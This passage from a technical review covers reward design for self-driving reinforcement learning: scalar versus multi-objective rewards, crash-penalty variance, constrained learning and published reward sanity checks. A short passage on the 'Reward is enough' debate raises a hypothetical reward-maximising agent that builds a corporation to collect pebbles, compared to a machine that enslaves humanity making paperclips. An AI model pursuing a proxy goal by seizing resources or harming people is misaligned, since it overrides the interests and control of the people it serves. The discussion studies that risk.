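A designer with several objectives, such as traffic flow and safety, can use a more direct test from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Each objective has its own reward, R₁ to R_k, and each policy has an expected return on each objective. The goal is any rule that ranks all policies by these returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum:

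R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k

The proof starts with how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The return is therefore a linear function of the frequencies.

Suppose two policies have the same expected flow and the same expected safety. They meet the goal equally well, so a single reward that matches the goal must give them equal returns. If a linear function has the same value whenever flow and safety are the same, it must be a weighted sum of the two.

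Four common kinds of goal therefore fail, except in special cases where the rule makes no real difference.

| Goal | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | By safety until it reaches the limit, then by flow | All policies reach the limit, none does, or flow and safety rank policies identically |
| Strict priority | By safety, with flow only as a tie-breaker | One objective is constant, or the two give identical or exactly opposite rankings |
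| Worst case | By the lowest of the returns | The same objective is always lowest |
| Number of targets met | By how many objectives reach their targets | No target separates one policy from another |

"Maximise flow provided safety reaches a threshold" is thus beyond any scalar reward on the same states and actions, unless the threshold is irrelevant.

Skalse and Abate prove a related limit on how rewards can express risk aversion. A designer might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this preference by applying a curve, such as a logarithm, that makes each extra point worth less than the last. But if two Markov rewards put every possible trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by rescaling and a constant shift, so no choice of step-by-step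 rewards can reproduce the curve. The result can fail in an environment where many trajectories are impossible, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail to make use of the exception.

Some safety requirements concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to stop before the junction". Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward exists for any one known environment, but that generally no single reward works in all of them. For example, the penalty that Kamran and colleagues used at junctions with a blocked view depends on whether the car can still stop in time, so it has to be calculated from the vehicle's braking limits. Penalties calculated for a car would permit speeds at which a loaded truck could not stop in time.

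### When the objectives belong to different people

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and those of the group, fit expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever each person's expected utility is the same under both. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In the reinforcement-learning version, objectives take the place of people. This version needed a new proof because there can be infinitely many trajectories, and policies can produce only some of the possible probability distributions over them.

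On a road, the objectives may belong to different people. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction every day and one of them has to wait 40 seconds. Either the same driver always waits, or they take turns and each waits an average of 20 seconds. If their waits have equal weight, the weighted total is the same in every case. If the weights differ, the total is lowest when the driver with the smaller weight always waits. No choice of weights makes taking turns the only best arrangement, even though it halves the longest average wait.

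Neither theorem requires the weights to be equal, or even positive. A designer could give cyclists a weight of zero and still satisfy both.

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) discuss rules that protect people who are worse off. Each person gets a separate objective, and a welfare function combines the results. The generalised Gini function sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the most weight to the worst off. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, having two drivers take turns waiting scores −20, while making the same driver wait every day scores 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 0 = −28. Nash welfare, the geometric mean of everyone's utility, has the advantage that its ranking doesn't depend on the scale used for each person.

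These functions have to apply to the accumulated totals. On any single day, one driver waits 40 seconds and the other doesn't wait, so the Gini score is −28 whether or not they take turns. The number of people is also a problem, because most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives. Most research uses two to four, far fewer than the number of people who use a busy junction.

### Does the whole ranking matter?

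Despite these negative results, a designer may only need a reward that ranks the right policy first, regardless of how it ranks the others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a scalar reward can make any stationary deterministic policy optimal, meaning any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is 0 for that action and −1 for every other. This also works for a fleet if each car has its own such reward, because its best action then doesn't depend on what the others do. But the designer would already have to know the right action in every state, so there would be no need to learn the policy.

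Some goals fail even this easier test. No Markov reward makes a 60/40 random mixture the only optimal policy. Abel and Ho, describing a 2021 result by Abel and others, explain that Markov rewards also cannot express certain sets of acceptable policies. Suppose a fleet must pass every obstacle on the same side, either left or right. Any Markov reward that makes both conventions optimal also makes it optimal to switch sides between obstacles. This goal breaks the fifth axiom, but including the fleet's earlier choice in the state solves the problem.

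Skalse and Abate argue that a reward must rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment. In Chen and colleagues' study of merging cars, three algorithms trained on the same team-average reward had very different collision rates in dense traffic, so at least some of them had almost certainly not found the optimal policy.

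In the junction example, the steady style passes 7 cars and causes 0.04 conflicts. With a conflict weight of 70, steady driving scores 4.2, cautious driving 4 and bold driving 3, which is the order the authority wants. But if training stops when the fleet is steady 90% of the time and bold 10% of the time, the fleet passes 7.3 cars and causes 0.046 conflicts, for a score of 4.08. It breaks the limit but scores higher than a fleet that always drives cautiously and causes no conflicts. A designer who used scores to choose between these two partly trained fleets would pick the one that breaks the limit.

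Raising the weight makes this kind of error smaller, but some mixtures that break the limit still outscore cautious driving until the weight reaches 75. At that weight, steady driving is no longer the best policy.

Still, a designer only needs to rank the policies that training might produce correctly, and an error of 0.006 conflicts a minute may be tolerable. But if cautious and bold driving are the only options, lowering the weight from 61 to 59 raises the optimal policy's conflict rate from zero to 0.1. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer could lose in the worst case by using a scalar reward to approximate a goal that no scalar reward can express.

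### "Reward is enough" and its critics

The dispute over scalar rewards became prominent when *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximising reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. The paper distinguishes this bolder claim from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent every goal.

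"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel that maximises food. To do this, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about their location. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, without separate rewards for either.

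Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. The claim about risk aversion seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the two papers use different definitions. Silver and colleagues let the environment, which produces the reward, depend on the entire history, so the reward can reflect aversion to risk in the final total. Such a reward still cannot express the junction's limit on average conflicts.

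Silver and colleagues defended scalar rewards as the general case and treated multiple objectives as a special case. In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a board game may have one clear objective but argue that most real tasks do not. They consider scalar rewards the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars.

Their other main objection is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects, and that invents technologies and builds a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources.

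Self-driving cars have to balance travel time and energy use against harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. Their engineers are unlikely to be experts in ethics or law. If the car estimates each objective separately, others can inspect the trade-offs and change them. After an accident, investigators could also see which objective the car had sacrificed. From a single total, they could learn only that the chosen action had the highest score.

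The two papers are largely about different questions. A simple reward might well produce a very capable driver, but the driver's trade-offs could still be unacceptable, and Silver and colleagues don't propose a reward that would make them acceptable. Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger case on safety, though their remedy is incomplete. Keeping objectives separate won't help if none of them measures near misses, and someone still has to decide how to trade them off.

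Silver and colleagues also suggest treating other agents as part of the environment, partly because a single agent's maximum reward is unique. That helps when one car responds to all the others, but a designer who trains the whole fleet still has to find out which equilibrium the cars will reach.

### Keeping the objectives in order

The simplest way to use a vector reward is to put its entries in strict order of priority. Options are then compared like words in a dictionary, by the first entry where they differ. Hausner proved in the 1950s that dropping the continuity axiom, while keeping completeness, transitivity and independence, leads to utilities of this kind.

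*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to decisions made step by step. It adds an axiom called Safety First, which says that any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. The agent then needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and it compares rewards only when options have the same probability of staying safe.

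Ordered utilities suit a requirement that outranks everything else, but they don't express the junction's limit because they still have to satisfy independence. If avoiding conflicts had strict priority, the fleet would drive cautiously and only 4 cars a minute would get through. To reach the 6.4 cars a minute that the limit allows, the designer would have to train the fleet with a separate constraint. On a real road, where almost any movement carries some risk, strict priority could keep a car parked.

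*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by allowing near-ties. Its driving agent has five objectives, in descending order of priority: safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), risk (keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each objective separately, a neural network predicts the range of possible returns from each action as well as the average, so a small chance of a very bad result remains visible.

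For each objective, the method constructs an imaginary ideal action by taking the best predicted return at each point in the range from worst to best outcomes. It scores each real action by how close it comes to this ideal. If two scores differ by no more than a set tolerance, the actions count as tied. Otherwise the method prefers the action closer to the ideal, and no lower-priority objective can reverse that preference. The agent considers the objectives in order of priority, eliminating actions as it goes, and picks at random from those that remain. It uses the same process during training to decide which future actions to learn from.

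Abouelazm and colleagues tested one learning car in CARLA, a driving simulator, at junctions that had no traffic lights and were not in the training set. The table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision, averaged over three training runs. A density of 1.0 means the simulator contained the maximum number of other road users.

| Method | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
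|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8 | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Weighted sum, several prediction heads | 27.2 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
| Separate predictions, averaged to choose an action | 40.3 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| Ordered objectives, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7 | 40.3 | 51.2 |
| Ordered objectives, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| As above, but order not used in training | 13.6 | 27.7 | 33.5 |

With a tolerance of 0.2 and the order used in training, the car crossed the junction successfully in 63.7% of runs in the densest traffic, compared with 43.4% for the weighted sum. When the car predicted the objectives separately but averaged the predictions to choose an action, it crashed more often than with a weighted sum, because gains in comfort or progress could again make up for danger.

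The tolerance mattered as much as the order. In the densest traffic, doubling it to 0.4 removed most of the advantage over the weighted sum. The designer no longer has to choose a weight for collisions, but must choose how large a difference in safety to ignore. Comparisons with a tolerance are also not transitive, because A can tie with B, and B with C, while A clearly beats C.

Even here, the choice of the best policy depended on a measure that didn't put safety first. Abouelazm and colleagues judged the versions by successful crossings and chose the one that used the order in training. The version that used the order only when choosing actions had fewer collisions at every density, by about 2 to 4 percentage points, although in the densest traffic the gap was well within the variation between runs.

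The cars trained on a weighted sum also used a single set of weights from earlier work, so better-tuned weights might have narrowed the gap. All the versions crashed far too often to be used on a real road.

The experiment had only one learning car, so it couldn't show how ordered objectives work when every car in a fleet learns at once. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a game with vector payoffs, unlike one with scalar payoffs, may have no Nash equilibrium. The cars would then have no stable joint policy.

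## Why does a large penalty for crashes not guarantee safe driving?

A designer using a single reward can try to discourage crashes with a very large penalty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that this fails when crashes are rare. With a modest penalty, a reckless policy can get more reward than a careful one, but a penalty large enough to prevent this makes the return vary so much that the agent struggles to learn from it.

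### The arithmetic of a rare crash

Suppose a car is learning to overtake. An episode without a crash earns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly it drives. An episode with a crash earns −r. If the car crashes with probability p, crashes contribute −pr to its expected return.

If a crash happens once in 10,000 episodes (p = 10⁻⁴) and the penalty is r = 100, crashes lower the average reward by only 0.01 points per episode. A reckless policy that earns an extra 0.05 points per episode from overtaking will therefore score higher than a careful one. For the penalty to outweigh ordinary rewards reliably, r has to be much larger than 1/p. Even r = 10,000 gives an expected penalty of only 1, which is half the range of the ordinary rewards.

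Lemma 3 in the paper shows what such a large penalty does to the variance of the return R:

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

Variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Crashes alone contribute pr² to the average squared return, and the average return is at most pr + 1 − p in absolute value. When p is small and r is at least 1/p, the average squared return is therefore far larger than the square of the average return.

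With a crash probability of p = 10⁻⁴ per episode and a crash penalty of r = 10⁴, the variance is about 10,000 and the standard deviation about 100. The typical error in an average over n episodes is 100/√n, so estimating the mean return to within 0.1 takes about a million episodes. A million episodes contain about 100 crashes, give or take 10, and each crash lowers the average by 0.01, which again gives an error of about 0.1.

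| Crash probability | Penalty that makes pr = 1 | Variance of the return | Episodes for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | about 1 billion | about 100 billion |

The last row uses the crash probability that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest as a target. Their merging episodes last about 25 seconds, so 100 billion of them would take roughly 79,000 years of driving. Dividing every reward by a billion would shrink the variance, but also the difference in reward between a good overtake and a bad one.

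The agent also crashes only once every 1/p episodes on average. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, that is about 790 years of 25-second episodes. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a policy trained on 630 years of simulated driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. A training run on that scale might include one such crash, but not the hundred or so needed for the estimate in the table.

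If a fleet of 50 cars shares a policy, each episode supplies 50 cars' worth of experience, which helps because crashes appear in training sooner. But if the cars also share a reward, a large crash penalty makes the credit assignment problem much worse.

### When the penalty teaches a car to stay still

Crashes are common at the start of training, so a large penalty discourages the car from trying to overtake. Suppose that staying behind a slower car or not moving at all earns −1, and a perfect overtake earns 1. If a crash earns −10,000, trying to overtake is worthwhile only if the car crashes less than about once in 5,000 attempts. An untrained car that crashes half the time loses about 5,000 points per attempt. It learns to stop trying, and then gets no practice that could make it better.

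*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes how crash penalties can teach cars to stop moving in a simulator where many cars are learning at once. A car that acts at random is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, so most of its feedback is negative. Its value estimates become too pessimistic, and training makes it less likely to accelerate until it eventually freezes. The researchers recommend enough random exploration for cars to reach their goals sometimes. Another option is to remove a car when it crashes, without a penalty, so that it loses only the reward for arriving.

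Other researchers have run into the same problem:

- In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), raising the collision penalty from 50 to about 1,000 produced cars that often did not even attempt a turn or merge.
- The driver model in *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) would have settled on braking to a standstill. The researchers added a minimum speed, low enough for a car to avoid a collision by braking gently.

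A stationary car avoids its own penalty, but on a motorway it delays and endangers everyone behind it.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes starting with a small collision weight and raising it to the designer's intended value as the car improves. This maintains an incentive to keep practising, but the variance problem returns as the weight rises and crashes become rare.

### How far does the argument hold?

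The strict requirement that r be much larger than 1/p assumes that crash-prone driving earns more than careful driving. Where careful driving earns almost as much, a small penalty can be enough. Sisask and colleagues report that Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. Their own reward, modelled on Gigaflow's, deducts at most 2 points for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second and gives 0.25 for each waypoint. Rewards of this kind can evidently lead to very low crash rates in simulation without penalties in the millions. On a real road, though, forcing a way into a gap may save time on most days and cause a crash only occasionally, which is the case Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

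Agents also crash often early in training, so they don't have to wait 1/p episodes to experience the penalty and learn that crashes are bad. But crashes become rarer as the agent improves. Cornelisse and colleagues' trained cars still collided at a rate of 0.44% in unseen scenes, or roughly once in 230, which leaves plenty of crashes to learn from. An agent that crashes once in a million episodes has far fewer, and its early crashes from basic mistakes may teach it little about the unusual situations that still cause it to crash.

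A simulator can keep producing crashes for the car to learn from by showing dangerous scenes more often. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains the standard method, importance sampling, which multiplies each result by the scene's real probability divided by its probability in the simulator. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one episode in 1,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those episodes and never crashes otherwise, so its overall crash probability is 10⁻⁴. If the simulator includes this scene in half of all episodes, each result from it gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A crash then counts as −20 instead of −10,000, but it happens in 5% of episodes, so the expected penalty is still 1. The variance falls from about 10,000 to about 20, so roughly 2,000 episodes estimate the expected penalty as precisely as a million would without importance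 sampling.

This means far fewer samples are needed to cover the dangers the designer has listed. Any danger not on the list now appears about half as often as before. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few vehicles. They add that the agent needs near misses as well as crashes, to learn which actions prevented a crash.

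*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses a related technique to generate tests. The technique starts from critical situations, deletes the uneventful steps between them, and passes the crash signal back along the shortened sequence.

Simulating rare events only helps if the simulated road users react realistically. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a hypothetical simulator that predicts one policy's accident rate perfectly. A new policy might, once in 100 million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator could easily omit their reaction, because the old policy never provoked it. Training constantly changes the policy, so a simulator that was accurate at the start may no longer be by the end.

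A learning algorithm can reduce variance by subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the return that doesn't depend on the chosen action. This removes differences between easy and difficult scenes, but not the uncertainty about whether a particular action will cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2016) add that the baseline is hard to estimate when returns vary so much. A network that predicts crash risk from near misses could do better, but it still needs enough crashes to learn which near misses are dangerous.

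None of these techniques makes it easy to prove that the finished policy is safe. According to the 2017 paper, human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the software.

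### Moving safety out of the reward

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed dividing the driving policy into two parts. One part learns what the car should try to do, which they call its desires. The other part, a planner that does no learning, turns the desires into a path and rejects any path that breaks a fixed safety rule.

They illustrate this with a double merge, where traffic arrives from two sides and some cars from each side must cross to the other. The learned part chooses:

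- a target speed;
- a position across the road, either in the middle of a lane or on the line between two lanes;
- a label for each nearby vehicle: give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it.

The planner compares possible paths for the next second, each specified by a position for every tenth of a second. It scores each path by how far it departs from the desires, with lower scores being better. For example, if the label is "give way" and the two vehicles' paths cross, the car should reach the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle, and any shortfall raises the score. The planner picks the lowest-scoring path that meets its hard constraints. The car must stay on the road and must not come close to the predicted position of any other vehicle at about the same time.

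Because the planner handles collisions, the reward needs no huge crash penalty, and the return stays within a narrow range. The learned part can be trained to merge smoothly without disturbing others. Its decisions are arranged in a hierarchy to reduce the return's variance further. Once the car has decided to change lane, its choice of labels can be evaluated over two or three seconds instead of 25.

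The cars first learned to imitate human drivers, then trained by self-play in two groups. One group learned while the other kept its policy fixed, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. The software was proprietary, and the researchers describe the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. They provide videos but no collision rates, so the case for this design depends on the reasoning behind it.

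That logic depends on predicting what other road users will do. If the planner predicts that a car in the next lane will hold its speed, but the car accelerates, a path that satisfies every constraint can still end in a crash. The plan also covers only one second. At 16 metres per second, the speed in the researchers' example, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. It could follow a path that is clear for the next second and end up too close to the car ahead to avoid hitting it.

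The 2017 paper deals with this weakness through a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The simplest rule sets a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a for time ρ and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

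Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then about 41 metres. If the rear car brakes whenever the gap falls below this minimum, it will not hit the front car as long as the assumptions hold. But if the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the minimum rises to 49 metres. Setting B to infinity would cover every possible case, because it assumes the front car can stop instantly, but the minimum would then be 80 metres. Under the proposal, regulators would choose these values.

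In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes the aim as rules that guarantee collision avoidance by mathematical proof. The guarantee covers only accidents that the automated car would cause. A car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. The braking values also have to suit the vehicle. For example, a loaded truck needs a lower braking rate.

Another kind of hard limit, the control barrier function, restricts how quickly a vehicle can use up its safety margin. If h measures the margin and must stay above zero, the rule is

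h(next step) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now)

With η = 0.2, as in an exercise from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the margin may shrink by at most 20% in each step. A margin of 0.5 could fall to 0.4 and then to 0.32, and could keep shrinking without reaching zero. A filter changes any action that would break this rule. However, obeying the rule now might leave no permitted action later. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) addresses this with "recursively feasible" barriers, which are meant to ensure that a permitted action always remains.

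### Letting training set the penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety inside the learning process but separates it from the reward. Each agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and the aim is to maximise the expected return J while keeping the expected cost C at or below a limit d. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most widely used technique is the Lagrangian method, which looks for

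max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J − λ(C − d)

The multiplier λ works as an adjustable penalty weight. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ can make its score as bad as we like, so no such policy can be the solution. If the policy meets the limit, the minimum has no extra penalty. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

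where α is a step size. The weight rises while the agents exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, so the designer sets a limit and doesn't have to guess a weight.

At the junction with a limit of 0.04 conflicts a minute, the best policy switches from bold driving (0.1 conflicts a minute) to cautious driving (none) when the weight λ passes 60. If the fleet always adopts the better policy, it alternates between the two as λ rises above 60 and falls back below it. λ rises by 0.06α in each bold round and falls by 0.04α in each cautious one, so the fleet ends up driving boldly 40% of the time and meets the limit exactly when averaged over training. But the policy in any one round is either too dangerous or more cautious than necessary, and a designer who saves the last one may get the dangerous one.

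Real training is less abrupt, but *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) also describes Lagrangian methods as prone to oscillation, broken limits and sensitivity to their settings. Its method instead rewards the agent for staying within the limit and gradually turns that reward into a penalty as the cost rises. The reward has to level off because an agent with too much incentive to be safe will, again, never reach its goal.

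If the limit is zero crashes, the standard update can never lower λ, because the measured crash rate can't fall below zero. Each crash raises λ, so the method drifts towards the enormous penalty it was supposed to replace. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier and aims for zero collisions, but caps the multipliers. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, it becomes a fixed weight and no longer enforces the limit.

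### Several agents with limits of their own

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended these methods to a team with a shared reward, in which each agent has its own costs and limits. Agents that each seem safe alone can be dangerous together, as when two cars enter a junction without noticing each other.

In their main algorithm, MACPO, the agents update their policies one at a time, in random order. Each agent looks for a change that raises the team's reward, keeps its new policy close to the old one, and satisfies its cost limits. The researchers prove that an agent's new cost is at most its old cost, plus the predicted effect of its own change, plus a margin that grows with how far every agent's policy has moved. Agents that update later in a round must therefore leave room for the changes that earlier agents have made. If the team starts within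 its limits, the theory guarantees that every update keeps it there and never lowers the expected reward.

The guarantee requires exact cost estimates and a check on how far the policy has moved in every possible state. Neither is practical with neural networks, so MACPO uses simplified formulas and averages over sampled states, which means an update can exceed a limit. When that happens with a single constraint, the algorithm takes a step that reduces the cost without using the reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian, a simpler version from the same paper, uses Lagrange multipliers.

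The experiments tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by different agents. The robots had to run or fit a peg into a hole without touching marked areas. Across five training runs per task, both algorithms quickly brought costs to zero or close to it, while three unconstrained algorithms often broke the limits. One of the unconstrained algorithms, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the safe ones on every task, so safety sometimes reduced performance. The unconstrained robots hit the marked areas often, so the experiments showed that agents can learn to respect a limit when violations are common, but they didn't test crashes that happen once in a million episodes.

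### Results from driving

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) uses a Lagrangian method to choose manoeuvres and a separate planner to carry them out. Its highest success rate was 99.5%, in light traffic. That is good for a simulator, but one failure in 200 merges would be far too many on a real ramp, even if only some of the failures were crashes.

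Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, present an algorithm for handling conflicts between reward and safety. At each update, it calculates one direction that would improve the reward and another that would reduce the safety cost. If the two conflict, it searches near their weighted sum for the direction that most improves whichever objective benefits less. In simulated multi-lane traffic, the car had fewer collisions than one trained with the same algorithm without this step, and the researchers report almost no constraint violations. They didn't compare it with other constrained methods.

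Both systems train a single car. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) trains many agents under constraints, but those agents control traffic lights. The constrained method earned more reward than three alternatives in every setting tested. This is encouraging for traffic flow, but it is not evidence about crashes between learning vehicles.

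Unconstrained multi-agent methods still seem to have room for improvement. With every vehicle automated, the best method in *Trust-MARL* (2025) had a 2.5% collision rate in the most demanding merging scenario, compared with 5.2% for fixed rules. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a policy trained with several learning agents had no collisions in 100 merges into recorded traffic, while one trained with a single learner averaged 3.6. But a policy with a true collision rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent merges without a crash.

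### Learned limits still need data

A constraint removes the need to choose r, but the agent must still estimate how often it crashes. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴, an estimate accurate to within 10% takes about 100 crashes, or a million episodes, the same number as for a penalty of 10,000. With fewer episodes, changes in the multiplier are mostly due to chance. It falls during a long run without crashes and jumps after a single crash, whether or not the policy is safe enough.

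*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that limits on expected cost protect the car only once training has converged. These limits also apply to a whole trip, so a car can take one serious risk and make up for it by driving carefully afterwards. The paper therefore adds a second constraint, with its own multiplier, that checks whether the next few states are safe. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two alternatives: a multiplier that depends on the current state, and a safety layer that replaces a risky action with the nearest one that an estimated cost model considers safe. All three methods rely on predictions of danger, which can be wrong in situations the car has rarely met.

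Because crashes are rare in training, designers usually limit something more common. In Zhang, Zhan and colleagues' study, the costs rise when the car follows too closely, leaves too little space beside it or drifts towards the edge of the road. These events happen constantly in training, so the agent can estimate the costs from far fewer episodes. But they are only a proxy for crashes. In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near-accidents reliably predict accidents in the rarest and most difficult cases, where the agent also has the least data for checking the proxy.

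## What do published reward functions for driving ask for?

A designer can find some faults in a reward function before training by calculating the return for a few simple trips. Bradley Knox and colleagues did this for published driving research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (released in 2021, published in a journal in 2023). They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten more closely and asked the papers' authors for missing details. Each of the ten reward functions scores the driving of one car.

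The researchers devised eight "sanity checks" for a reward function:

| Check | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless? |
| 2. Preference order | Does it rank trips as people would? |
| 3. Indifference point | At what crash risk does driving score no better than staying parked? |
| 4. Loopholes | Do trained agents behave badly in ways that the reward encourages? |
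| 5. Missing attributes | Does it leave out an outcome that people care about? |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the trained agent behaved well? |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the reward formula, discount factor, time step or rules for ending an episode? |

Failing any of checks 1 to 4 means that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the others is a warning.

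### Hints about how to drive

Knox and colleagues summarise the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A crash is an outcome, while keeping to the centre of the lane is a method that usually helps, so rewarding it is reward shaping. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to overtake, steer straight, stay in the same lane or keep far from other vehicles.

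Each of these habits is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lane discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A real cost such as fuel can also discourage a useful manoeuvre, but if the designer has weighted it correctly, the car will burn the fuel whenever avoiding a crash is worth more. A hint has no correct weight, because nobody values lane-centring for its own sake.

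Some forms of shaping, such as potential-based shaping, are guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged. To use them, a designer has to specify the true reward separately from the shaping terms. The researchers studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight made this separation or discussed any guarantee. Only two acknowledged that they were using shaping. One of those, on a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

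Only three of the eight papers reported the return their trained cars achieved. Without the return, readers cannot easily tell whether frequent crashes came from a bad reward or from an agent that failed to maximise a good one.

### Crash halfway or stay parked?

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer the parked car. One of the ten reward functions couldn't be checked this way because crashes seemed to be impossible in that paper's task. Of the other nine, seven gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

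The table shows four of the nine reward functions. One was published with the CARLA simulator in 2017, and another comes from CIRL, a 2018 system that learned to drive in CARLA. The other two, for crossing junctions (2018) and for driving through crowds (LeTS-Drive, 2019), are the only ones that ranked parking above the crash.

| Reward | Penalty for the collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
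|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Junctions | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | about 2,326 | about −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For LeTS-Drive, the paper's appendix prints the crash return as −515.71. The reward formula gives −2,342, which also matches the appendix's later results.)

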